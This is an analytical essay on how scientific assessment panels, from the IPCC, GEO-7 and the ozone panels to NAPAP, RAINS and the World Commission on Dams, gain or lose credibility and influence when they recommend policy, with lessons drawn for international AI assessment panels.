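In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson. They gave each of more than 1,200 American adults his biography and one Facebook post, as one of the team explained in The Conversation. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos. In the mildest, Wilson only gave information. In others he discussed policy options, urged people to act or recommended a particular policy. Each person then rated how credible Wilson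 was.

Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the scientist's credibility suffered only when he called for new nuclear power plants. People trusted him just as much when he recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he only gave information. None of the posts changed people's trust in climate scientists as a group. Kotcher and colleagues concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some forms of advocacy.

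Wilson recommended a specific policy in both the nuclear post and the carbon dioxide post, so recommending can't explain why only the nuclear post hurt his credibility. More likely, many readers disliked nuclear power and rated him less credible for proposing it.

The team presented the result cautiously. They hoped it would help scientists discuss advocacy without relying on "intuition or anecdote", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). In a commentary published with the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

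### Flu shots and storm warnings

If people punish a scientist for advice they dislike, controversial advice should damage the scientist's credibility more than mild advice does. Beall, Kotcher and others from the same university tested this in October and November 2015 on 2,453 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. This time Dr Wilson was the writer of a newspaper opinion piece on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change.

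Each piece came in three versions. In the flu piece, the information-only version described how dangerous and costly the disease is. The mild version also proposed a law requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings. The controversial version proposed a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. In both proposals, Wilson said that his own research and that of many other experts supported the measure. The other topics followed the same pattern. For severe weather, the mild measure was a system of alerts and the controversial one restricted building on the coast.

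Participants rated Wilson's honesty, competence, concern for society and six other qualities on an eight-point scale, and the researchers averaged the nine ratings. The average across all versions was 5.77. The table shows how each version's average differed from that of the information-only version of the same piece. The figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which the researchers published after finding errors in their data, though their conclusions didn't change. An asterisk marks a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

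| Topic | Mild measure | Controversial measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

Mild recommendations never significantly reduced Wilson's credibility, and on two topics they increased it compared with recommending nothing. This may be because people who have just read about a danger want to know what to do about it. Only recommending compulsory flu shots clearly reduced his credibility, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. But with only about 200 people reading each version, the researchers could not reliably detect differences much smaller than a quarter of a point, so the apparent loss for marijuana could be real.

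Beall and colleagues concluded that the topic and the particular measure mattered more to credibility than how controversial the measure was. A flu-shot law and limits on coastal building both restrict people's freedom, but the flu-shot law would apply to everyone, while most Americans don't own land by the sea. By the same reasoning, an AI panel might lose little public trust by recommending outside testing, which would tell a few companies what to do, and more by recommending that children be kept off chatbots, which would tell millions of families what to do.

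Readers of the compulsory flu-shot version also thought Wilson cared less about serving and informing the public, and they were more likely to suspect that politics was behind the piece. Across all the topics, people rated him as more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public and less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. The belief that he wanted to persuade them was never linked to lower credibility. These links may run in either direction, because the researchers couldn't assign beliefs about motives at random. People who already trust Wilson will probably think well of his motives.

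### Breaking a promise not to persuade

An earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, described by Beall and colleagues, matters more for panels that have promised not to prescribe. The researchers led some people to believe that climate scientists aim to inform the public and others that they aim to persuade it. A persuasive message increased trust among people who expected persuasion and reduced it among people who expected information. An informative message did the reverse.

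A body like the Climate Change Committee, which Parliament ordered to give advice, therefore risks less credibility by giving it than a panel whose mandate says "non-prescriptive". The UN AI Panel has told its readers to expect information, so it risks disappointing them when it writes that legal incentives "are needed". The experiment tested individual readers' reactions to scientists, so it offers only limited evidence about institutions, but it suggests that a panel that wants to recommend policies should say so openly and change its mandate first.

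Scientists can't fully protect themselves by sticking to evidence, either. *Controversy matters* included only messages about dangers that already had scientific support. Another study by the same research group, *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, looked at scientists who only warn of a risk. It found that warnings about controversial subjects changed how people saw the scientist's politics and credibility. The effects were stronger for marijuana than for climate change. Readers seem to guess a scientist's politics from the choice of subject, before the scientist has recommended anything.

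### When a journal endorses a candidate

Unlike the invented Dr Wilson, who spoke for himself, *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, spoke as an institution when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment published in 2023, Zhang tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. He registered his plan in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. About 2,000 voters read about the endorsement and about 2,000 others did not, according to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023).

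Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. They were also less likely to ask for the journal's information about COVID-19 when Zhang offered it. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin point out in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* that these Trump supporters' trust in scientists in general also fell, though by considerably less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

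The COVID-19 result is the most worrying for an assessment. The endorsement had nothing to do with vaccines, yet some readers who disliked *Nature*'s politics no longer wanted vaccine information from it. Defenders of evidence-only assessment expect an unwelcome recommendation to damage trust in unrelated findings in the same way.

However, endorsing a candidate in a two-party election is much more partisan than recommending outside testing for AI agents, because it tells almost half the voters that they are wrong. *Nature*'s experience probably shows what an institution risks when readers think it has sided with a party. A panel that recommends a measure popular with both parties has less reason to worry, but one whose recommendations all happened to match one party's manifesto might well suffer as *Nature* did.

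### Do people want scientists in policy debates?

In surveys that Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published in 2021, majorities of both Germans and Americans supported policy advocacy by climate researchers, as did most of the climate scientists surveyed. Cologna then led a larger survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025. In it, 83 per cent agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science, and 52 per cent agreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy.

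A bare majority is weaker support than the 2021 headline suggests, though some of the other respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. The question was also about scientists in general. People who like the idea of scientists in policymaking may change their minds when a scientist proposes something they would have to pay for, as the flu-shot result shows.

### From one scientist to a panel

The experiments leave several gaps when applied to an international panel. All the participants were American. They read a short passage once, with no opposing reply, whereas a government or industry that dislikes a real recommendation will attack it for months. Except in Zhang's study, they also judged one person, and it is hard to know whether 40 experts from all over the world would get more or less benefit of the doubt than Dr Wilson.

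A more basic problem is that the experiments measure averages. If a recommendation makes most people trust a scientist slightly more and a few trust him much less, the average may not move. That is a good result for a scientist who writes for newspapers, but it shouldn't reassure a panel that needs every government's consent, because a few governments that object strongly can stop the process.

### How a global report lost its summary

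In December 2025 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published the seventh edition of its *Global Environment Outlook* (GEO-7). It is more than 1,200 pages long and has 287 authors from 82 countries. For the first time since the series began in 1997, governments failed to agree on the accompanying summary for policymakers.

The governments had themselves asked for a report that went far into policy. The plan they adopted in October 2022, quoted in UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, called for "solutions pathways" and for guidance on the practical steps of adopting policies, including their timing, trade-offs and unintended consequences. Henri Rueff, a coordinating lead author, told Allheilig in *We need stronger international cooperation, not less* that earlier editions had mainly documented problems and that this one concentrated on solutions.

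This plan resembles options mapping, but many of the solutions are worded as instructions. Slides that GLOBE EU posted from a presentation of the report include "Phase out fossil fuel subsidies and investments" and "Shift to environmentally sustainable and healthy diets". The report's measures include taxes on meat, subsidies for plant-based food and a universal basic income, according to a Guardian article that Witness Radio republished. The report also estimates that climate action would bring $20 trillion a year in benefits by 2070.

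Governments commented on drafts in two rounds, and their delegates met in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October 2025 to approve the summary line by line. UNEP's rules require consensus. According to the news agency AFP, whose reporters had seen the minutes, Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and subsidies that harm the environment (Taipei Times, 2025).

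Accounts differ on which countries did the blocking. *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025* (Kosolapova, Allan and colleagues, 2026) names the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran. The Guardian lists Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina, a major beef exporter, and adds plastics and eating less meat to the disputed subjects.

The United States didn't send a delegation, but one of its officials joined by video near the end and objected. "Nonattendance does not mean a lack of influence," a coordinating author told SDG News. Robert Watson, the British scientist who co-chaired the report, told BBC News that the Americans had said they could not agree with most of it, including everything on climate change and biodiversity, and that a few countries had "basically just hijacked the process". Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, defended the countries' right to disagree.

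### Were the recommendations to blame?

Most of the disputed passages we know of were about remedies that governments would have to act on, such as phasing out fossil fuels, eating less meat and ending subsidies. The countries that objected had much to lose from them. Governments had agreed on a summary for every earlier edition of GEO, which gave more space to problems. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that they failed to agree on one for GEO-7 because it recommended too much.

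But the United States rejected the findings on climate change along with the remedies. It also objected to much more than GEO-7. According to Kosolapova and colleagues, in 2025 it stayed away from IPCC meetings, sent no official delegation to the climate summit in Brazil and formally rejected the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. When the UN Environment Assembly met in December, the United States complained that the assembly was straying from its core mandate, according to the Nation.

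Other governments were obstructing other processes too. Russia and Belarus blocked experts their own region had nominated to two scientific committees on chemicals, which left eastern Europe without any members. Delegates at several IPCC sessions spent a lot of time arguing about routine administration. None of these disputes was about a recommendation in a report. At the Nairobi meeting itself, the UK and 27 other countries complained of "diversion attempts to question the scientific nature of this process", and Rueff described the objections as "procedural rather than evidential".

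An evidence-only GEO-7 would probably not have won American support in October 2025, but it might have had fewer opponents. Saudi Arabia has approved many IPCC summaries after bargaining over their wording, and a beef exporter has little reason to fight a report that makes no dietary recommendations. The recommendations therefore seem to have enlarged the existing opposition, which makes it harder for the remaining governments to isolate the objectors.

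An assessment can discuss policy and still be approved. IPBES won approval for its nexus assessment, which included 71 response options, ten months earlier. But that was before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the authors' restraint and how much from the change in American policy.

### What UNEP lost

UNEP published the full GEO-7 report with an executive summary, and Andersen said the report's integrity was "above question". No government seems to have shown that any number in the report was wrong.

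GEO-7 lost the governments' agreement. Kosolapova and colleagues think that policymakers will find it harder to act on the science without an agreed summary, which would have been more detailed and technical than the executive summary. The effect showed within weeks. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), delegates to the Environment Assembly could not agree on how to mention GEO-7 in UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029, so they left it out. They did welcome its launch in their ministerial declaration, which commits a government to less than building the findings into a work programme would.

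Blocking a summary may also make a report easier to ignore later. The United States objected to "restatements of documents not endorsed by all Member States" in the assembly's texts. GEO-7 became such a document at the Nairobi meeting, where the United States and other countries blocked its summary.

Cash and colleagues would call this a loss of legitimacy more than of credibility. A Saudi delegate can believe every figure on emissions and still refuse to approve a sentence about phasing out oil. Rueff makes a similar distinction when he says that scientific findings without government endorsement lose "political legitimacy". The two AI assessments don't ask for government approval, so they have no approved summary to lose, but governments that criticize them can still withhold money, cooperation or votes.

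### Approval with reservations

Watson had been through a similar dispute as director of the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which about 400 experts wrote with sponsorship from the World Bank and several UN agencies. Its guidelines ruled out prescribing policy, but companies such as Monsanto and Syngenta still pulled out before the end because they thought its treatment of genetically modified crops was unfair.

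At the final meeting in Johannesburg in April 2008, 58 governments approved the summary, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve it. Australia could not agree with all of the report's assertions and options, and Canada wanted a more balanced and objective analysis of some of them. The main disagreements were over biotechnology and trade, in which all three countries had strong interests as big food exporters.

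The assessment described the evidence on the benefits and harms of genetically modified crops as mixed, and it did not call for a ban. Countries that export the crops still treated this description much as they would have treated a recommendation. A rule against recommending policies can't prevent this kind of objection, because governments care about how a sentence will affect their exports, whether or not it recommends anything.

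The IAASTD kept its summary because dissenters could record their reservations while everyone else approved the text. In Nairobi in 2025, under a consensus rule, governments with comparable objections blocked the whole summary. How much a recommendation harms an assessment therefore depends partly on the procedure. A panel that lets governments record their dissent can write more about policy with less risk of losing its summary, but some important countries will have publicly disowned the text.

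### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

Perhaps the worry about advice is misplaced, and assessments lose credibility mostly through mistakes and conflicts of interest. The IPCC's worst crisis, in the winter of 2009–10, supports this view. One chapter of its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if they kept melting at the current rate. Glaciers that large can't melt so fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, not from peer-reviewed research, and in January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret.

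The passage contained no advice, and it had not appeared in the summary that governments approved. Yet it made headlines around the world, two months after somebody had published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics treated the two stories as one scandal. Newspapers also accused the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of a conflict of interest, because he ran an energy institute in Delhi and advised several companies. An audit by the accounting firm KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally.

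In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August its committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. The committee called for stronger review, clearer rules on sources that are not peer-reviewed and a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC didn't have. Governments adopted such a policy in 2011.

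The committee also noted that critics had accused the IPCC's leaders of promoting particular climate policies in public statements, and it warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. It wanted guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC and how.

The committee's warning is too strong as a claim about the public. In the later American experiments, scientists often recommended policies without any measurable loss of credibility, and sometimes they gained some. But the committee had a point about governments. If an assessment's leaders promote a policy, a government that dislikes it has reason to doubt that the chair will treat its comments on the draft fairly. Under consensus, even a small minority of governments can block agreement.

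Errors and advice also do different damage. The glacier mistake made people wonder what else in the report was wrong. That is a loss of credibility in the strict sense, and the IPCC could address it by checking its sources and answering its reviewers. But no amount of checking would have persuaded Saudi Arabia to accept a phase-out of oil. A panel that fears for its scientific reputation should therefore work on review and on declaring interests before it worries about whether its text makes recommendations.

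Mistakes do more damage to a panel's credibility when the panel or its leaders have taken sides. When the IPCC exaggerated the melting of glaciers, opponents could present the error as proof of bias because people already suspected the panel of leaning that way. If its chair had been known for opposing climate policy, the same error would have looked like carelessness. Both AI assessments face this problem because their chairs campaign publicly on AI. If one of the reports overstated a danger that its chair has warned about for years, few governments would believe it was an accident.

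## Which assessments changed policy, and why

Governments can believe an assessment and still ignore it. In the 1980s, the United States and Europe both asked scientists for help with acid rain. European governments used a computer model to settle how much each country would cut its pollution, while the US Congress passed a law that made almost no use of a research programme that had cost half a billion dollars. The pollutant was the same, so the difference must come from how the scientists addressed policy, when they reported their findings, or what the politicians already wanted.

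### Half a billion dollars of research

Acid rain forms from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which come mostly from coal-fired power stations and vehicles, and it can fall hundreds of miles from the source. In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) and gave it ten years to study the causes and effects and to recommend ways of limiting the damage. NAPAP chose to present only evidence in its annual reports, without policy recommendations. When auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, asked why, officials replied that the science was still too uncertain, according to GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987).

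The programme was also late with its reports. Its managers had planned to summarise the research in 1985, 1987 and 1989, but by February 1987 they had published nothing because a new director was rewriting the first report. Through 1985 the programme had spent $6.7 million on these assessments, about 5 per cent of its roughly $133 million in research funds. It had also cut back its work on the economic effects of acid rain, which the law required, because officials thought the natural sciences needed the money more. Members of Congress deciding whether to make power companies cut their emissions would have wanted that work.

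Congress was considering how much to cut sulphur dioxide before NAPAP had finished its ten years of work. In the winter of 1990 Kulp, the programme's former director of research, wrote that Congress was already debating several bills. Each would cut emissions from coal-burning plants by about 10 million tons a year, or roughly half. President George H. W. Bush signed the law that November.

Rubin, in *Global warming research*, puts the total cost of NAPAP, the US acid rain research programme, at $500 million and calls the programme "largely irrelevant" to the 1990 law, though its science won praise. Russell, in *NAPAP*, also concludes that it had practically no influence. He blames too little effort to assess the findings, slow and unclear communication, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full explanation. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* instead treats the law as the programme's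 legacy. But the law's coming after the research doesn't show that the research influenced it, and Rubin and Russell give specific reasons for thinking that it didn't.

Rubin notes that the Reagan administration had favoured research over immediate cuts, so NAPAP was still useful to opponents of controls for as long as it lasted. After 1990, with a law in place, Congress gave it the clearer task of reporting periodically on acid rain. Tol wants the IPCC to do a similar check of past policies.

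### From a lake's limit to a country's target

In 1979, European countries agreed on a treaty about air pollution that crosses borders. Under a 1985 protocol, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level. A flat rate is easy to negotiate, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur lands. A tonne of sulphur may do little harm on chalky soil but can kill fish in a Norwegian lake.

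For the next protocol, negotiators used a model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). Its builders worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which Eastern and Western countries had founded together during the Cold War. The method turned a limit for each patch of land into a target for each country:

1. National scientists estimated the "critical load" of each area, meaning the most acid that its soils and lakes can take without long-term damage. They mapped these loads onto squares 150 kilometres wide.
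2. Meteorologists calculated what share of each country's sulphur falls on each square.
3. The modellers estimated what it would cost each country to remove more and more of its sulphur.
4. Negotiators chose how close to the critical loads they wanted to get, which gave a limit for every square.
5. The computer looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that respected all the limits.

The computer had to find the lowest total cost of keeping a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + b at or below L in every square. Here E₁ and E₂ are the emissions of two countries, a₁ and a₂ are the shares that land on a given square, b is the sulphur that arrives from elsewhere, and L is the limit.

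In an invented example, country A emits 1 million tonnes a year, and 4 per cent of it lands on a lake district. Country B emits 2 million tonnes, and 1 per cent lands there. The lakes receive 60,000 tonnes in total, 40,000 from A and 20,000 from B, which is 40,000 more than their critical load of 20,000. Negotiators decide to close 60 per cent of that gap, so the amount landing on the lakes has to fall by 24,000 tonnes a year.

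Protecting the lakes is cheaper if A makes the cuts, even though removing a tonne of emissions costs £600 in A and only £200 in B. A has to remove 25 tonnes to keep one tonne out of the lakes, which costs £15,000, while B has to remove 100 tonnes, which costs £20,000. The cheapest solution is for A to cut its emissions by 600,000 tonnes, or 60 per cent, for £360 million. A flat cut of 40 per cent in both countries would protect the lakes equally well but cost £400 million.

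In reality each further tonne costs more to remove than the last, and the model had to meet targets in hundreds of squares at once, so it spread the cuts more widely. Negotiators chose to close 60 per cent of the gap under the protocol they signed in Oslo in 1994. As a result, Sweden had to cut its emissions by 80 per cent from the 1980 level by 2000, Spain by 35 per cent and Greece not at all. Governments still bargained over the results, and Britain agreed to an 80 per cent cut with a deadline of 2010.

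The modellers mapped options: they could show what it would cost to close different amounts of the gap, and they left the choice to governments. Their influence on policy was unusually clear, because the treaty lists national numbers that negotiators could not have worked out without a model of this kind. The treaty's effect on air quality is less certain, because British power companies were already switching from coal to gas and much of eastern Europe's heavy industry collapsed after 1989.

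Governments probably trusted the model partly because they had supplied much of its data. A minister who doubted the critical loads for his country's forests had to raise it with his own scientists. NAPAP's researchers had better funding, but their work wasn't designed around a particular decision.

### The ozone panels

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Governments agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it. They also agreed to review these controls at least every four years from 1990, after hearing from expert panels each time. The experts therefore knew in advance when governments would need their advice.

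Separate panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) is closest to policy, and its terms of reference are unusually precise. According to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the panel presents technical information, and "recommendations when specifically requested", but "does not recommend policy".

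A technical recommendation in this sense answers a question from governments about whether something works. For example, TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) evaluates a method that Canada submitted for destroying unwanted chemicals, and ends the evaluation with a recommendation. In the invented case of the AI agents, a panel working on these terms could recommend a testing method as reliable if governments asked about it, but it couldn't recommend making the tests compulsory.

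TEAP writes its reports by consensus but must include minority views, so an engineer who thinks a substitute is dangerous can have that view reported to governments even if the other members disagree. Tucker and colleagues would like the UN AI Panel to do something similar. Governments nominate TEAP's members, but the members may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. TEAP also may not judge whether a country's own plans and regulations have succeeded, which rules out evaluations that could embarrass ministers.

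UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999) sets what the panels reported beside what governments went on to decide:

| Meeting | What the panels had reported | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Human-made chlorine and bromine cause the Antarctic ozone hole; industry has begun work on substitutes | Phase out CFCs completely; set up a fund to help developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Substitutes in every sector would allow a virtual end to CFCs by 1995–97; methyl bromide, a pesticide, is a significant threat to ozone | Bring the phase-out dates forward; start controlling methyl bromide |
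| Vienna and Montreal, 1995–97 | Alternatives exist for methyl bromide, except for treating goods in quarantine or before shipment | Speed up its phase-out in rich countries and set a schedule for developing ones |

The Copenhagen decision matches the advice most closely. Governments moved the CFC phase-out date for rich countries from 2000 to 1996, within the period the panel had called feasible. UNEP projected that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would keep rising under the 1987 rules alone, and would fall for part of the century only with the Copenhagen decision.

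People who had led the panels helped edit this account, and a table that lists findings next to decisions shows which came first but not whether one caused the other. Industry was also moving away from CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, days after scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. By 1992 many multinational companies were giving up the chemicals faster than the treaty required. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, TEAP told governments which ones worked, and governments then tightened the treaty. TEAP was only one part of that cycle, but probably an important one, because it made it harder for governments to claim that a phase-out was impossible.

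The panel was valuable partly because its technical committees brought together engineers from industry, officials and academics. In 1998 the committees drew on 230 experts from 46 countries. Rand and Singh (1998), in *Importance of the Teap in Technology Cooperation*, argue that the panel also helped to spread the substitutes it identified. Engineers from companies that sell substitutes have an interest in which ones governments favour, and the panel now has a code of conduct with rules on disclosure.

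### Forty-five per cent by 2030

In October 2018 the IPCC published the special report on warming of 1.5 degrees that climate diplomats had requested. Its best-known finding is that in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 degrees, with little or no overshoot, the world's net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. In scenarios that keep warming below two degrees, they fall by about 25 per cent by 2030 and reach zero around 2070. The report didn't recommend one limit over the other.

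The British case shows how such a figure can become law. A week after the report came out, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee whether the UK should change its long-term target. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Parliament adopted the target in June. The EU, Japan and South Korea also chose 2050, and China chose 2060. At the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, governments wrote both of the IPCC's figures, 45 per cent by 2030 and net zero around the middle of the century, into their joint decision.

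Some of this would have happened without the 2018 report. Sweden had adopted a net-zero target for 2045 in 2017, and governments had already agreed in Paris to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The report gave them a date for net zero and a percentage to cut by 2030. The 2030 figure has had much less effect. Global emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2018, so a cut of 45 per cent by 2030 is out of reach.

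At the climate summit in Katowice in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait wanted only to "note" it. They couldn't agree, so the final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead of its findings. The dispute looks less important in hindsight, because by the end of 2021 the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia had all announced net-zero targets, although the Trump administration has since abandoned the American one. An assessment may therefore have more influence than the official wording suggests. Governments argued over the same verbs when they discussed the IPBES reports in Panama in 2025.

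### Twenty-six guidelines for dams

The World Commission on Dams went further in recommending policies than any of these assessments. In the 1990s, protests against large dams made lenders reluctant to pay for them. The World Bank and the conservation body IUCN helped set up the commission in 1998, with members from both sides of the dispute and South Africa's water minister, Kader Asmal, as chair. Its 12 members had to review how well large dams had served development and draft internationally acceptable guidelines for planning, building and running them.

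The World Commission on Dams published its report in November 2000. It contains five core values, seven strategic priorities and 26 guidelines. According to Moore, Dore and Gyawali (2010), in *The World Commission on Dams + 10*, most organisations broadly accepted the values and priorities, but agreement broke down over the guidelines. Moore had been a commissioner.

John Briscoe, then the World Bank's senior water adviser, thought that many of the World Commission on Dams' guidelines were impractical. One required the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples to any dam that affected them. Another barred lenders from financing new dams until the grievances left by old ones were resolved. *Overreach and Response* (Briscoe, 2010) quotes what governments told the Bank. India found the guidelines "not acceptable", Ethiopia called the commission's conclusion "totally unacceptable"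 and Nepal reported a consensus that the guidelines could not be implemented. Brazil warned that financing for new dams would be paralysed if the Bank made them binding. China, which had withdrawn its commissioner in 1998, proposed renaming the report "Anti-dams and anti-development".

In 2003 the Bank endorsed the values and priorities but said it would not comply with the guidelines. It argued that the consent rule would let one group veto decisions that the state should make for the whole community.

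Asmal protested that these were guidelines "with a small 'g'" and not laws. But Briscoe counted more than 60 uses of the word "compliance" in the chapter that contains them, so governments had some reason to expect lenders to enforce them.

Briscoe isn't neutral, since he was the main author of the Bank's response. Campaigners also accuse him of encouraging governments' refusals, which he denies. But he and Patrick McCully, a leading campaigner against dams, both think the commission could write such a strong report only because governments had no real power over it. Briscoe adds that the commission promised to show stakeholders a draft but didn't. Keeping governments out gave the commissioners more freedom, but it also left the governments that build dams with no stake in the text.

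German and Japanese aid agencies and the bank HSBC accepted the World Commission on Dams (WCD) report as a basis for decisions. River Resource Hub's *Governments and funders that endorse the WCD recommendations*, a list by campaigners, adds the Swedish aid agency and export credit agencies in Switzerland and the United States. The African Development Bank planned to work the guidelines into its own, according to the Mail & Guardian. The clearest case is the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), the law behind its carbon market. It required member states to ensure that developers would respect the commission's criteria when they approved hydropower projects above 20 megawatts for carbon credits.

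Most of the institutions that borrowed from the guidelines finance or give credit for dams in other countries, so the guidelines placed little burden on them, whereas India, Ethiopia and China would have had to apply them at home. The institutions' rules also cover only the dams they pay for, and Moore and colleagues note that China and private investors have become major funders with different approaches to safeguards.

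*Addressing conflict over dams* (2022) argues that the commission's true significance was political and that focusing on its recommendations hides how bold the attempt was. That is a fair point about a commission that got builders and opponents of dams to sign the same report, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether to build a dam.

### What officials ask for

Researchers have mostly studied how assessments affect governments by looking at laws and treaties. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Science-policy*, instead surveyed the officials who coordinate each country's work with the UN climate convention, asking about the scenarios that scientists use to describe possible futures. Of 278 officials, 57 replied, and 17 of those answered only some questions. Officials from rich countries were overrepresented. The survey was done before the IPCC's sixth report was published.

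The scenarios from the 1.5°C report scored highest of six sets, with 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness in treaty negotiations and almost 4 for national policy. The other sets scored only slightly lower, and with so few replies the ranking could easily have been different. Officials gave policy roadmaps, which lay out steps for reaching a goal, the highest average score for designing national policy, though again by a small margin.

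About 77 per cent of the officials thought scenarios would be more useful if scientists explained them more simply, but 21 officials wanted more detail about their own countries. One official from an EU country said the country had based its carbon neutrality plans on scenarios from 2000 because the newer data were too complex. Others asked for the costs of different measures, or for the mix of policies that would achieve a given cut in emissions. Officials from poorer countries also wanted training and technical staff, and were more likely to want a single "best guess" scenario. Modellers usually avoid giving one because they want to show a range of futures.

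These officials are asking for something close to an options map with a short summary. Governments have not always allowed the IPCC to supply one. After its first report, the American and Russian delegations kept climate policies out of the assumptions behind its next set of scenarios, and the restriction also applied to the set after that. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the IPCC should reconsider how cautious it is about neutrality. Several of them work on scenarios, so they have an interest in making scenarios more useful, but the officials' comments support their conclusion.

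The officials were less keen to help write the scenarios. Only 61 per cent thought involving policymakers would make scenarios more relevant, and those who knew scenarios well were the most doubtful. Some feared that governments with no commitment to cutting emissions would obstruct the work. RAINS avoided that problem by letting governments supply data and choose the level of protection while the modellers kept control of the calculations.

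### How much of the ozone story can anyone copy?

The ozone panels, often cited by people who want to improve assessments, worked on an unusually manageable problem. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to make money from the replacements. By contrast, oil, coal and gas have thousands of producers and billions of users.

The substitutes mattered even more. They weren't ready when governments signed the treaty, and UNEP's account describes a lack of them in 1985. By 1992 the panel had identified some for every use of CFCs. Some uses of other chemicals never got a good replacement, and there the phase-out stalled under the same panel, rules and treaty. Governments have exempted methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, and TEAP was still reviewing alternatives in its 2026 report. Airlines still need halon, a fire-fighting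 chemical, and the panel is still estimating when stocks will run out. AI also has few leading developers, but nobody can offer a harmless substitute for a capable AI agent.

Researchers also tend to study successful assessments, such as those on ozone, and rarely write about reports that had no effect. If most of those reports also had precise terms of reference and rules on minority views, these features wouldn't explain the ozone panels' success. NAPAP and the seventh *Global Environment Outlook* (GEO-7) help correct this bias because both had a government mandate and fell short.

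| Assessment | How it spoke to policy | Goal agreed beforehand? | What governments did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPAP | Evidence only | No | Passed the 1990 law largely without it |
| RAINS | Options | Yes, lower acid deposition | Wrote national targets into a treaty |
| TEAP | Technical options and advice on request | Yes, ending the use of ozone-depleting chemicals | Brought phase-out dates forward |
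| 1.5°C report | Conditional target | Partly, in the Paris Agreement | Adopted net-zero targets, but missed the 2030 figure |
| Dams commission | Recommendations | No | Rejected the guidelines where they build dams; some funders borrowed them |
| GEO-7 | Solutions, often worded as instructions | Partly, in separate treaties | Failed to agree on a summary |

Whether an assessment recommends policies doesn't predict its influence very well. NAPAP stuck to evidence and had little influence. The ozone scientists who traced the Antarctic hole to human-made chemicals also stuck to evidence, and governments acted on their findings within a few years. The dams commission's policy recommendations met refusals, while the carbon budgets recommended by the Climate Change Committee have all become law.

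Whether governments had already agreed on a goal is a better guide to which assessments changed policy. Governments that had agreed used experts to work out dates and amounts. The experts may not have mattered much, since governments that agree on a goal are also more likely to act without advice. RAINS is the strongest evidence that experts added something, because governments that had agreed to reduce acid rain could otherwise have settled for another flat percentage cut.

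The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) is evidence that an assessment needs its own budget and staff, and that its managers need to start from the decision it is meant to inform and when that decision will be made. Russell likewise recommends giving assessment as high a priority as research. This lesson doesn't depend on any success story, and panels can apply it without waiting for governments to agree.

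Aid agencies could adopt the dams commission's guidelines without the consent of India or China, but they couldn't make either country follow them. For an international panel, a finding that a government can turn into a number or a rule for its own country is more likely to last than a standard that someone else must enforce.

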